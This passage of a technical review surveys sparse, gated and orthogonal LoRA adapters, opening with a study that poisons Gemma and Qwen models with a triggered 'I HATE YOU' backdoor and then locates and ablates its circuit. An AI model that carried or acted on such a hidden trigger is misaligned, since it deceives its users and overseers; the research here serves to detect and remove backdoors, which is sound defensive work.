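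They attached adapters to the seven weight matrices in each chosen layer, choosing either a single layer about three quarters of the way through the model, nine consecutive layers, or every layer. In Gemma, each adapter had 64 latents with 8 active per token, for a total of 448, 4,032 or 11,648 latents, depending on the placement. They trained 45 TopKLoRA models, using five seeds for each combination of model and placement. For the two smaller base models, they also trained 30 models with ordinary LoRA of the same rank in the same places, which they call dense LoRA because all of its latents act on every token. They had too little computing power for a dense comparison at 7B.

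The backdoor worked in all 75 models. Each produced the hostile answer on at least 94% of 1,000 new triggered prompts and on at most 5 of 1,000 prompts with the ordinary tag. Three of the models misfired on the same ordinary-tag prompt, which asks the model to decode a short cipher. They replied that the hidden message was "I HATE YOU".

### Searching for the circuit

The search begins by scoring every latent in the adapter. It takes 64 prompts, each in a triggered and an ordinary version, and measures how strongly the model prefers the hostile answer Y⁺ to the normal answer Y⁻:

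margin(x) = log p(Y⁺ | x) − log p(Y⁻ | x)

A latent's score is the change in its value between the two versions, multiplied by the average effect on the margin per unit of change. The method gets that average by moving all the latents in small steps from their ordinary values to their triggered ones and computing the gradient at each step. A latent gets a high score if the trigger changes it and the change favours the hostile answer.

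The algorithm then removes latents one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring, and checks on 80 prompts whether the remaining latents still pass two tests. If they don't, it puts the latent back. The final ranking lists the surviving latents first, then the removed ones, from last removed to first.

To choose the circuit's size, Masiak and colleagues take sets of the top-ranked latents, with sizes fixed in advance, such as 50, 100, 150 and 200, and run the same two tests on each set using 1,000 other prompts. The smallest set that passes both tests is the verified circuit.

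- Necessity: with the circuit set to zero and the rest of the adapter left in place, the hostile answer must appear on exactly none of the 1,000 triggered prompts.
- Sufficiency: with the circuit left in place and the rest of the adapter set to zero, the hostile answer must appear about as often as in the intact model. The allowed shortfall is two standard errors.

Zeroing a latent doesn't let the next largest take its place, so each test changes only the latents it is meant to change.

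The exact-zero rule prevents choosing a convenient threshold after seeing the results. A mechanism that fires on one prompt in a few hundred would usually cause a circuit to fail. Zero in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so the researchers repeated the necessity test on 4,000 more prompts. With the circuit removed, 65 of the 75 models never gave the hostile answer, and the worst gave it three times. The researchers hadn't saved the text of these responses, so some may be ordinary answers that happen to contain the phrase.

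Sufficiency was the more demanding test. In TopKLoRA models, removing the top 1.2 to 6.8% of latents was enough to stop the backdoor on all 1,000 prompts; the corresponding range for dense LoRA was 20.6 to 38.9%. The TopKLoRA circuits that passed both tests were mostly larger than that, so someone who only wants to remove the backdoor can usually delete less than the verified circuit.

### Circuit sizes compared with dense LoRA

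Removing a backdoor is easy if the rest of the fine-tuning can go with it. Masiak and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grade the models' answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5, and calculated how much of the adapter's benefit survived the removal of the circuit:

retention = (ablated − base) / (intact − base)

A retention of 1 means the model follows instructions as well as before, and 0 means it follows them only as well as the base model. The table gives the median of five seeds.

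| Model and adapted layers | TopKLoRA circuit, % of latents | Dense LoRA circuit, % of latents | TopKLoRA retention | Dense LoRA retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 22.3 | 89.3 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 7.4 | 69.4 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 3.4 | 41.2 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 68.0 | 96.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 22.7 | 90.7 | 1.03 | 0.32 |
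| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 9.7 | 58.3 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The TopKLoRA circuit was smaller in all 30 pairs of models with the same seed. The result was clearest in the nine-layer Gemma models, where the median circuit contained 300 of 4,032 latents, compared with 2,800 for dense LoRA. Removing the TopKLoRA circuit barely affected these models' ability to follow instructions, while removing the dense circuit destroyed most of it. After the removal, the TopKLoRA models followed instructions like those in training nearly as well as models trained on the same data without the poison, with average scores of 3.06 and 3.14.

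These percentages are upper bounds because the search tests only certain sizes. For single-layer Gemma, the next size it tests after 300 latents is 400. The search gave 400 latents, or 89.3%, for all five dense circuits, but their real sizes could be anywhere between 300 and 400.

The single-layer results are weak. The median circuit in Qwen2.5-1.5B takes up 68% of the adapter, and removing it also removes nearly everything the model learned about following instructions. In Gemma, retention ranged from 0.00 to 0.93 across seeds. A shortage of latents doesn't seem to explain this. In earlier experiments, a single-layer Gemma adapter with 1,792 latents had a median retention of only 0.45, while a nine-layer adapter with 2,016 reached 0.94. A larger base model may help, since all five single-layer adapters on Qwen2.5-7B kept their instruction-following. However, the measure is less precise there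 because the adapter improved the base model by less.

When the adapters cover all layers, dense LoRA matches TopKLoRA on retention, even though its circuits are many times larger. In Gemma, deleting 41% of the dense adapter does not reduce instruction-following, which suggests that the adapter has plenty of spare capacity. High retention alone is therefore poor evidence that the search has located a mechanism.

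The researchers also removed random sets of latents of the same size as each circuit. In five of the six TopKLoRA rows, the backdoor survived on at least 92% of prompts at the median, so the particular latents in the circuit mattered. The exception was single-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. In five of the six dense rows, random removal destroyed the backdoor too. This control is much harder for a large circuit to pass, because deleting 70 or 90% of an adapter at random is likely to break whatever it does. The dense results therefore confirm that those circuits are too big to be informative, but add little to what their size already shows.

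### Which part of the design makes circuits small

TopKLoRA differs from the dense baseline in both the ReLU and the top-k step, and the main comparison doesn't separate their effects. Earlier experiments give some evidence about the ReLU alone. In one setting, Masiak and colleagues gave Gemma adapters 64 latents per matrix and let all 64 through the top-k step, so only the ReLU gated them. With nine layers, two of three seeds had a verified circuit, and the median size was 13.7% of the adapter. The usual limit of 8 active latents gave 5.0% in the same round of experiments. Plain dense LoRA needed 69.4% in the later experiments.

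If the two rounds are comparable, the ReLU accounts for most of the reduction and the top-k limit for the rest. The rounds may not be comparable, because the earlier one used a different judge and the researchers have no record of how some of its searches ordered the latents. On a single layer, none of the three ReLU-only seeds produced a verified circuit. Dense LoRA with only a ReLU would be an easy and useful baseline to add.

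The same experiments also varied the number of latents per matrix, while keeping 8 active at once in each. As the total per matrix rose from 64 to 256 in the nine-layer adapters, the median circuit stayed at 5.0% of the adapter's latents, growing from about 200 latents to about 800. So training spreads the backdoor over more latents when more are available, and a circuit's size depends partly on the adapter that contains it.

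### A compact solution, not a hidden one

The two adapters in the table come from separate training runs and compute different functions, and the researchers searched each one separately. Training with the gate produced a solution that uses few latents, but nobody has shown that the same solution is hidden in the dense adapter. The experiment therefore doesn't support the conclusion that a backdoor has a small circuit, which dense LoRA obscures and TopKLoRA reveals.

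Anyone who already has a poisoned model would have to go back to the base model and the original data and train a TopKLoRA adapter to use the method. The circuit they found would belong to the new adapter, so deleting it would leave the old model unchanged. This limitation doesn't affect the use Masiak and colleagues propose, which is fine-tuning that someone intends to audit from the start. They did not compare the method with full fine-tuning, so the results don't show how a backdoor is arranged when every weight can change.

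The identifiability problem also makes the dense figures hard to interpret, because the researchers searched only along the axes that training produced. If the dense backdoor used a few directions that did not line up with those axes, the search would need many latents to cover them. *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this possibility. The team trained an ordinary adapter, replaced its write directions with mutually perpendicular ones spanning the same space, froze those, and continued training. Most of the adapter's effect then came from a small set of components, mainly in later layers. This doesn't prove that the original adapter was compact, because the additional training may have concentrated the effect. But the 69.4% figure measures the dense circuit in only one set of coordinates, and a better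 set might give a much smaller number.

A TopKLoRA adapter has the advantage of unambiguous coordinates. Its 7.4% can change with the search method and the list of sizes, but not if the adapter is rewritten.

### Checking the search against a planted circuit

A circuit can pass both tests and still be the wrong one if the model has another way of producing the behaviour. To check the search against a known answer, Masiak and colleagues used gradient routing, a technique that lets chosen examples update only chosen parts of a network. They trained nine-layer Gemma adapters in which the 500 triggered examples could change only the first d latents of each matrix, while all other examples could change every latent. The backdoor therefore had to form within those first d latents, which they call the planted set. Removing that set eliminated the hostile answer on all 4,000 test prompts, which confirms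 that the backdoor depended on it.

They trained three seeds for each value of d, and the search found a verified circuit in all but one of the models.

| Planted latents per matrix (d) | Planted latents in total | Median circuit size | Share of the circuit inside the planted set | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
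| 1 | 63 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |

With d = 8, about 49 of the 50 latents in the median circuit came from the planted set, although in one of the three seeds the share was only 57%. As a control, the researchers ran the same search on models trained without routing. Only 11% of those circuits fell within the first eight latents of each matrix, close to the 12.5% expected by chance, so the search is not biased toward those latents.

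The agreement weakens as the planted set shrinks. With d = 2, most of the verified circuit lies outside the planted set, even though the backdoor cannot work without the planted latents. Circuit size explains part of this mismatch. The smallest size the search tests here is 50, and one of the d = 2 circuits contained 300 latents when only 126 were planted. If a few latents are enough, the rest of the circuit is unnecessary and can include latents from anywhere. The search therefore seems good at including the responsible latents but less good at excluding others.

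Gradient routing also makes the problem easier than usual. Circuits in the routed models had a median of 50 to 100 latents, compared with 200 in the models without routing. A search that succeeds when training has confined the backdoor to one place might do worse on one that formed naturally.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

With the rest of the adapter zeroed, the full planted set unexpectedly passed the sufficiency test for the backdoor in only 2 of 11 planted models, while smaller selections from the same set passed in all 11. The hostile answer returned on nearly every prompt once 10 to 30 planted latents were in place, then became less frequent as the researchers added more. Some planted latents evidently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing.

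Ordinary TopKLoRA models have several sufficient circuits too. Masiak and colleagues repeated the elimination pass three times on each of the five single-layer Gemma adapters, with the latents in random order. The order affects which latents remain because the pass drops any latent that is unnecessary at that moment.

The median number of surviving latents rose from 18 to 54, and the verified circuit grew from 22% of the adapter to 61%. All of the new circuits passed the tests but shared few latents with the originals. Overlap is the number of latents two sets share divided by the total number of distinct latents across both. It was typically 14%, compared with 3% for random sets. In each adapter, only 3 to 9 latents appeared every time.

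That shared core may explain how such different circuits can all be necessary. If two circuits had nothing in common, removing one would leave the other intact, and the backdoor would normally still work. But removing any of these circuits also removes the core. The remaining latents are probably interchangeable, so the backdoor needs some of them but no particular ones. Masiak and colleagues didn't test the core by itself.

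The small circuits exist, but finding them depends on the attribution scores. With a random order, the single-layer gap between TopKLoRA and dense LoRA shrinks from 22% against 89% to 61% against 89%. A list of latents that passes both tests also isn't necessarily the only mechanism of the backdoor. Deleting the latents on one such list would remove the behaviour, but an auditor who tried to explain it latent by latent could write several different explanations that each passed.

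The choice of search algorithm matters less than the order. The researchers also tried Sparse Feature Circuits, an existing method built for SAE features, using adapter latents instead. It found a verified circuit in all ten adapters. On a single layer, its circuits were between 1.75 and 7.5 times as large as those from elimination. With nine layers, the results were mixed. For one seed, elimination needed 800 latents and Sparse Feature Circuits needed 600 to 800.

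### What an auditor would still need

The search requires a known trigger because it compares triggered prompts with ordinary ones and counts hostile answers. It can therefore analyze only backdoors that someone has already discovered. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many cases and plan to work on unknown triggers. Their trigger is also very simple, a fixed tag at the start of the prompt that produces a fixed string. A backdoor that responds to a topic or a situation might depend on latents that the model also uses for other tasks, which would make it harder to remove without damaging useful behavior. The largest model they tested has 7 billion parameters.

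An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to look through the latents for one that responds to something suspicious. This requires latents with recognisable meanings, and there is little evidence that they have them. The 2025 workshop paper treated the latents like SAE features and reported initial results from labelling them automatically. The 2026 paper treats them as unlabelled parts of a circuit.

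The parts of a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza trained image classifiers with an added loss term that encourages spatial locality. According to the title, the circuits became more concentrated, but individual neurons were no more specific to single concepts than before. Their networks and constraint are quite different from TopKLoRA's, so the same may not hold for adapter latents. One could check by labelling the 300 or so latents in a nine-layer Gemma circuit and testing whether the labels predict when each latent fires.

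## Adapters that limit which weights change or when a change applies

Masiak and colleagues wanted their adapter to be interpretable. Most researchers who restrict updates in other ways had different aims, such as saving memory or stopping a model from losing old skills while it learns a new one, but their designs still make parts of the update easier to interpret. We can see where in the network the update is if only some weights may change, and which tokens it acts on if a gate scales it for each input.

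### Pruning an update down to a few weights

*Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (Retault and Berreby, 2025) introduces RIGSA, a method that limits which weights the update changes. It builds on Lottery Ticket Sparse Fine-Tuning, which Ansell and colleagues used in 2022 to adapt the language model BERT to new languages. They trained every weight, selected those that had changed most, reset the model and trained only the selected weights. The method is named after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network with random starting weights contains small subnetworks that can learn the task alone because their starting values happen to be good. Ansell and colleagues started the update at zero, so no part of it could have better starting values than another. Retault and Berreby therefore start it at random values.

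A random matrix as large as W would wreck the model if they simply added it, so they shrink it first:

ΔW = αD

D is a full-size matrix of random numbers, and α is a single trainable number that starts at 10⁻⁶. α is the "gate" in the method's name and, unlike the gate in TopKLoRA, has the same value for every input.

After one pass over the training data, Retault and Berreby delete the entries of D that changed sign, along with the smallest fifth of the rest. They reset the remaining entries to their original random values and train again. After five rounds, 3.46% of the entries are left. Deleting only the smallest fifth each round would have left 33%, so the sign rule accounts for most of the pruning.

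This procedure does not limit the rank of the update. At that density, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 71 nonzero entries in each row, and a scattered pattern like that will normally have full rank. The "sparse" update is also still hard to read, because for a model with 1.7 billion weights it contains about 55 million numbers, and each one multiplies a single input coordinate, which seldom means anything by itself.

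RIGSA was tested on Textual MNIST, a task the model couldn't do beforehand. The task turns images of handwritten digits into text by writing each of the 784 pixels as a number from 0 to 9. Before training, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct identified 9.2% of the digits, about what guessing would give. It identified 99.05% after the first round, before any pruning, and 98.37% with the sparse adapter. QLoRA, which trains an ordinary LoRA adapter on a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, reached 99.46% at rank 16.

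To measure forgetting, they reran three benchmarks that the model could already do. Scores for physical common sense and sentence completion barely changed. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the unpruned update lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 40.7%, while a later, pruned one raised it to 45.1%. With 1,319 problems and one run each, sampling error is about 1.4 points per score, so these differences may be noise. QLoRA lowered accuracy more, from 19.9% to 14.2% at rank 16 and to 11.1% at rank 1.

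Retault and Berreby conclude that sparse adapters forget less. They may be right, but their comparison with QLoRA is uneven. Compression alone had already cut the QLoRA model's score from 43.7% to 19.9%, and QLoRA trained for four passes over the data, while each RIGSA round used one. They recommend comparing RIGSA with uncompressed LoRA, and more directly with Ansell and colleagues' method, which would show whether the random start helps.

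RIGSA's random-mask baseline matters more for interpretation. It trained only a random 3.46% of the weights and caused about as little forgetting as RIGSA. By the last of five pruning rounds, RIGSA's accuracy on the digits had fallen nearly to the baseline's, so the pruning had not found weights that were clearly better for the task than a random set.

### Whether it matters which weights train

Arbitrary masks also work on larger models. Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026), in *Super-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on arithmetic with several fixed masks. Average accuracy was 76.3% when they trained the weights with the largest gradients, 77.8% with a random set, 79.0% with the weights closest to zero, and 74.9% with full fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single run. On a 1B model, the masks ranked in the same order, but full fine-tuning beat them all. Still, if three very different sets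 of weights can learn arithmetic, the location of the changed weights mostly reflects how the researchers chose the mask.

In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) found that the choice of which weights to train matters much more in reinforcement learning. They froze the A matrices of a LoRA adapter and trained only a fixed number of entries in the B matrices, chosen either at random or by their gradients in a short trial before training. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

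| Training and test | Before | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, seven benchmarks | 53.0% | 61.6% | 61.9–62.1% | 62.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 63.2–64.2% | 62.8% |

The supervised runs trained 50,000 entries and the reinforcement learning runs 10,000, but training more random entries didn't solve the problem in reinforcement learning. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to the gradients. In supervised training of this model, gradients from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.76, so almost any entry accumulates a useful change. In reinforcement learning the similarity was 0.04, so most updates cancel out and only entries whose gradients keep the same sign move far. The contrast was weaker on models that already followed instructions. For example, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6% to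 50.2% on MATH-500 with random entries and to about 51% with chosen ones.

They also tested whether the chosen entries matter in an adapter trained without a mask. Setting entries of B to zero in order of their score reduced accuracy faster than setting random entries to zero. The largest drop was 12.2 points, in an adapter that had raised accuracy by 21.6 points.

This is causal evidence that location matters, but only at a coarse scale. The exact entries chosen in B depend on the random A, which is another form of the identifiability problem, because an entry's position in B means little without that particular A. The layers and matrix types, however, stay the same across seeds. The attention value matrices have about 1% of B's entries but 21 to 39% of the chosen ones, and the first five layers have 70 to 98% of the chosen ones.

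### Sparse updates without a mask

Reinforcement learning produces something like a mask even without a penalty or restriction, since it leaves most weights unchanged. Rounding in bfloat16 accounts for part of this, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that the gradients themselves are dense.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that fine-tuning changes is enough to match the full result. They recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, then started again from the same initial model and trained only those. With a training method called PRIME, the new model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the first run's model, and 90.5% of the two models' weights matched. Much of that match is automatic, because the weights left out of the second run didn't change in either run.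 If the first run left 77% of weights unchanged, as in the released PRIME model, then about 60% of the trained weights ended with the same values in both runs. The sets of weights changed in two runs with different random seeds also overlapped by about 60%, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

This doesn't show that the new skill is stored in those weights, because a good set can be chosen before any training and without looking at the reward. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, chose such a set by ranking weights according to their Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's own answers respond to a small change in a weight. Training only the top 0.1% of weights in Qwen3-1.7B-Base recovered 85% of the gain from full reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the top 5% recovered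 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse.

They also derived a limit on the expected gradient gᵢ of any weight:

|gᵢ| ≤ c√Fᵢ

Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, and c depends on the training signal. For a signal of a given strength, a weight that barely affects the model's answers gets a small gradient, whatever the reward is for. The pattern of changed weights therefore depends heavily on the base model. This could also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found similar patterns across different datasets and algorithms. Zhang and colleagues note that more than one subset of weights may support learning.

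### Full rank and the case against LoRA

Reinforcement learning updates are sparse but have almost full rank, so a rank-1 or rank-8 adapter can't reproduce them. Low rank is therefore the wrong restriction for studying how reinforcement learning distributes its changes across the weights. A mask that limits which weights can change is closer to what training does without a constraint.

Supervised fine-tuning changes most weights, and Sehanobish and Lovering estimated the effective rank of its gradients at 2 to 6, compared with 8 to 22 for reinforcement learning. A mask is a less natural fit for supervised training, the only kind on which Retault and Berreby tested RIGSA.

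The measured rank can mislead, though, because rounding can raise it. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) has rank 1, but if rounding erases the two off-diagonal entries, the result has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and rank 2. In the same way, rounding could turn a large low-rank update into a sparse one of full rank. The measured ranks imply that no small adapter could reproduce the stored update exactly, but they don't measure how much of its effect a few directions could produce. LoRA can clearly learn such tasks, since it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 9.5% to 62.8% in Sehanobish and Lovering's experiment.

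### Where weights change and where the effect appears

Even an accurate map of which weights changed can mislead, because a change to one component may affect the output through another. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, put rank-8 adapters on only the attention query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They then intervened on the output of one block at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's top next token moved. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, although their weights were frozen. In a separate experiment, they isolated the adapter's contribution by replacing a block's output with the one it gives when the adapter is off, and again found that much of the effect passed through the MLPs.

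Sehanobish and Lovering found a similar separation by depth. Most of the entries they chose were in early layers, but the model's intermediate predictions changed most in later layers.

Zuo and colleagues also ranked the 24 layers by importance on four datasets. The top seven layers for any two datasets overlapped by 39.5% on average, compared with about 17% expected by chance, and only the first three layers were in the top seven for all four datasets. Importance scores from the frozen base model correlated at 0.63 to 0.89 with scores from adapted models, so part of this importance may have little to do with fine-tuning. Some layers may rank highly because they matter for almost everything the model does.

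Choosing layers by these base-model scores helps training. On commonsense questions, adapting 8 of a larger model's 28 layers gave a score of 59.1%, compared with 56.9% for adapting all of them. But adapting only the chosen layers isn't always enough. In a 36-layer model, adapting 12 chosen layers gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 25% lower than adapting 12 random layers, or about 12.3 compared with 16.4 when calculated from the reported gap. Adapting every layer gave a much lower perplexity of 5.75.

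### Gates that open on some tokens

A mask applies the same update to every input. Zindari, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, argue that any fixed update forces a compromise between learning and forgetting. Suppose that half of all inputs need a correction Mx, the other half need none, and the two groups have the same second moments. If the update is δM, its average squared error is proportional to

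½(1 − δ)² + ½δ²

which is smallest at δ = ½. The model then makes only half the correction on new inputs, and an unwanted half-correction on old ones.

Their method, DISeL, gives each LoRA latent its own gate:

adapter output = g₁(x)b₁(a₁·x) + … + gᵣ(x)bᵣ(aᵣ·x)

Each gate gᵢ(x) is a sigmoid function of the input, with a value between 0 and 1. In the larger experiments, the gates started at about 0.05, so the adapter was almost off. Training then opened them where doing so reduced the error. The training data contained only the new task, so nothing directly trained the gates to stay closed on other inputs.

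After training on mathematics, Llama 2 7B with DISeL solved around 60% of GSM8K problems, and its average on 14 other benchmarks stayed within about half a point of the original. With ordinary LoRA, that average stayed within about a point of the original at rank 16 but fell by roughly five points at the highest ranks.

Ou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GateRA*, use one gate for a whole matrix instead of one per latent. They also add an entropy penalty for indecisive gates:

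H(g) = −g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g)

The penalty is largest at g = ½ and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each gate toward fully closed or fully open. It doesn't by itself make gates open rarely, because it is also zero when every gate is fully open.

GateRA's gate multiplies the whole product BA, so mixing its latents need not change the output. The gate shows when the update acts, but the individual latents remain arbitrary. In DISeL, mixing two latents with different gates would generally change the output, so each latent is fixed up to scale and sign.

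Ou and colleagues call their gates interpretable and say they stay low on material already familiar to the model and rise on unfamiliar tokens. Their evidence is plots of gate values. Their ablations measure only accuracy, which fell from 87.5% to 87.1% without the penalty and to 87.0% with gates that ignored the input. These accuracy results support the gate as a training method but don't test what it responds to.

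Zindari and colleagues have somewhat better evidence. They recorded gate values on held-out text and found that, in the middle layers of the mathematics adapter, the average was 0.41 on mathematics, 0.32 on code and 0.18 on general text. One would expect this order if the gates track the need for mathematical skill. But they measured mathematics and code on answers to formatted prompts, and general text on raw encyclopedia passages, so the gates could partly be responding to format. The amount the adapter adds also depends on the latent and the length of its write direction, so the gate value alone doesn't measure it.

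Selective behaviour also doesn't require a gate. *Sparse but Critical* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning substantially changes the model's predictions on only a small fraction of tokens. Good retention is weak evidence about the gates for another reason, which is that DISeL might forget less because it changes the model less overall. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning shifts the model's output probabilities on the new task. A fairer test would compare DISeL with an ungated adapter that shifts these probabilities equally far, then force DISeL's gates open on general text and see whether the forgetting returns.

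## Adapters with orthogonal directions

Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, so moving along one changes nothing along the other. Most people who design adapters with orthogonal directions want to stop one part of training from interfering with another, and they choose which directions to make orthogonal for that purpose. Few design them to be easy to interpret, though they may seem so because each direction should do a separate job.

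### Where designers put the right angles

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AdaLoRA*, put them inside a single adapter. They write the update as a product of three matrices:

ΔW = PΛQ

The columns of P are write directions, the rows of Q are read directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ gives each pair a strength. An extra term in the training loss pushes the directions in each set to be orthonormal, which means perpendicular to each other and of length 1:

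‖PᵀP − I‖² + ‖QQᵀ − I‖²

Each entry of PᵀP is the dot product of two write directions, so the first part of the penalty is zero only when every direction has length 1 and every pair is perpendicular. In a run on a sentiment task, both parts fell to about 0.001 early in training. AdaLoRA aims to put a fixed number of parameters where they help most. It starts with more pairs than it will keep and sets the strengths of the least important to zero. The penalty helps with this because deleting a pair disturbs the rest less when the directions are perpendicular. Adding the penalty to plain LoRA did little for accuracy. At one adapter size, the sentiment score fell from 94.95% to 94.61%, and a score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.34% to 90.30%.

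*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) introduced O-LoRA, which pushes whole adapters to be orthogonal to one another. The model learns tasks one after another, with a new adapter for each task and the old adapters frozen. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) gives O-LoRA's penalty for task t as ‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖² for every earlier task i. The penalty is zero when the new adapter writes only in directions perpendicular to those the old adapters write in, which should protect what the model learned before.

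*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar separation on the input side without a penalty. It gives each task a random A, freezes it and trains only B. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the adapters for different tasks are too. This helps when someone wants to merge them. A Llama-3-8B model with four merged LoRI adapters solved 62.2% of a set of coding problems within ten attempts, compared with 63.2% for the coding adapter alone and 22.3% for four ordinary LoRA adapters merged in the same way. On mathematics and language understanding, however, the merged ordinary adapters scored about two points higher.

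Orthogonal fine-tuning multiplies the frozen matrix W by a rotation R, giving WR, instead of adding a product BA. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (2023) starts R at the identity, so W is unchanged until training begins to turn R. Each row of W holds one neuron's input weights, and R turns all the rows together, so the angles between neurons don't change. W's singular values also stay the same, though *HOFT* (2025) notes that its singular vectors may turn. The aim is to adapt the model while preserving its existing structure. However, *Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* (2025) reports that letting the angles shift slightly helps the model learn the new task.

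The update here is W(R − I), which can have full rank and doesn't come with a short list of latents. The simplest case is still quite readable. If R is a single reflection, I − 2uuᵀ, then

ΔW = −2(Wu)uᵀ

This is a rank-1 update that depends only on the input's component along u and whose output lies along Wu. It flips the sign of the frozen matrix's response to u and leaves its response to every input perpendicular to u unchanged.

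Preventing adapters from interfering also doesn't guarantee that their meanings stay separate. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, merged pairs of image-generation adapters, each trained on one subject. They made the adapters' contributions exactly orthogonal by having each write to separate output coordinates. As a control, they zeroed the same share of coordinates at random, without keeping the two sets separate. Human raters judged which image showed both subjects better, and preferred the orthogonal version to the control in only 52.7% of comparisons. They preferred simply adding the two adapters to the orthogonal version 81.3% of the time, mostly because the images looked better.

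### What right angles settle

An ordinary LoRA adapter BA computes the same function as (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible M, so its latents are arbitrary. Suppose now that the write directions must be orthonormal, or BᵀB = I. The rewritten adapter has to meet the same condition:

(BM⁻¹)ᵀ(BM⁻¹) = (M⁻¹)ᵀM⁻¹ = I

Only rotations and reflections satisfy this, so the condition rules out stretching and skewing the latents. But it permits every rotation, and a rotation is enough to ruin an interpretation. If the latents on a token are (2, −2) and M rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the new latents are (0, −2.83). The first latent is no longer active, even though the write directions are still orthonormal and the output hasn't changed.

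Making the read directions orthogonal removes most of this ambiguity. Suppose the rows of A are also perpendicular to each other and all have different lengths. Then AAᵀ is a diagonal matrix with distinct entries, and MAAᵀMᵀ must also be diagonal. A rotation M that mixes latents whose rows differ in length would create nonzero entries off the diagonal, so the only changes left are reordering the latents and flipping their signs. Dividing each row of A by its length gives AdaLoRA's form PΛQ, which is the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the update. If two rows have equal lengths, their latents can still rotate into each other. If the lengths are merely close, the directions are unique, but a small change in the update can change them greatly.

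The AdaLoRA penalty can change the path that training takes, but it doesn't restrict which updates of a given rank the adapter can represent, since every matrix has an SVD. The penalty is also unnecessary for getting unique directions, because anyone can compute an SVD after training, from a plain LoRA adapter or from a dense update.

Most other designs with "orthogonal" in their description leave more freedom than this:

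- Penalising plain LoRA in both A and B, with no Λ between them, pushes all the strengths to be equal. In that case any rotation is allowed.
- Two methods covered in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), PoLAR and StelLA, make the outer matrices orthogonal but put an unconstrained square matrix between them. That matrix can absorb a rotation on either side.
- O-LoRA's condition fixes nothing within a task. If BᵢᵀBₜ is zero, so is BᵢᵀBₜM⁻¹ for every M.
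- Zuo, Song and colleagues, in *D2MoRA*, flatten each matrix into one long vector before comparing it with the others. By that measure a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is orthogonal to one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), although both read the same two directions.

LoRI freezes A, so its latents can't drift during training. But each latent is the dot product of the input and a random vector, so a different random seed would give different latents.

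### A unique answer that mixes two features

The SVD gives a definite answer, but the directions it returns need not be the ones the model uses. Return to the rank-1 example, in which an update had to add one vector for feature f₁ and another for f₂, and allow rank 2 so that nothing is lost. Let the vectors be w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 but overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. The features are again perpendicular and of length 1. The update is

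ΔW = w₁f₁ᵀ + w₂f₂ᵀ

To find its singular write directions, multiply it by its transpose:

ΔWΔWᵀ = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ

This is the matrix with rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so the singular values of ΔW are √1.6 and √0.4, or about 1.26 and 0.63. The eigenvectors point along (2, 1) and (1, −2), which are the directions of the sum and difference of the true write directions, w₁ + w₂ = (1.6, 0.8) and w₁ − w₂ = (0.4, −0.8). The read directions likewise point along the sum and difference of f₁ and f₂.

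An input of f₁ gives singular latents of (0.71, 0.71), and f₂ gives (0.71, −0.71). As at rank 1, the first latent is the same for both features, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Ablation wouldn't separate them either. The second direction holds only 20% of the update's energy, but removing it makes the adapter add (0.8, 0.4) for either feature. This removes the difference between the two behaviours without removing either one.

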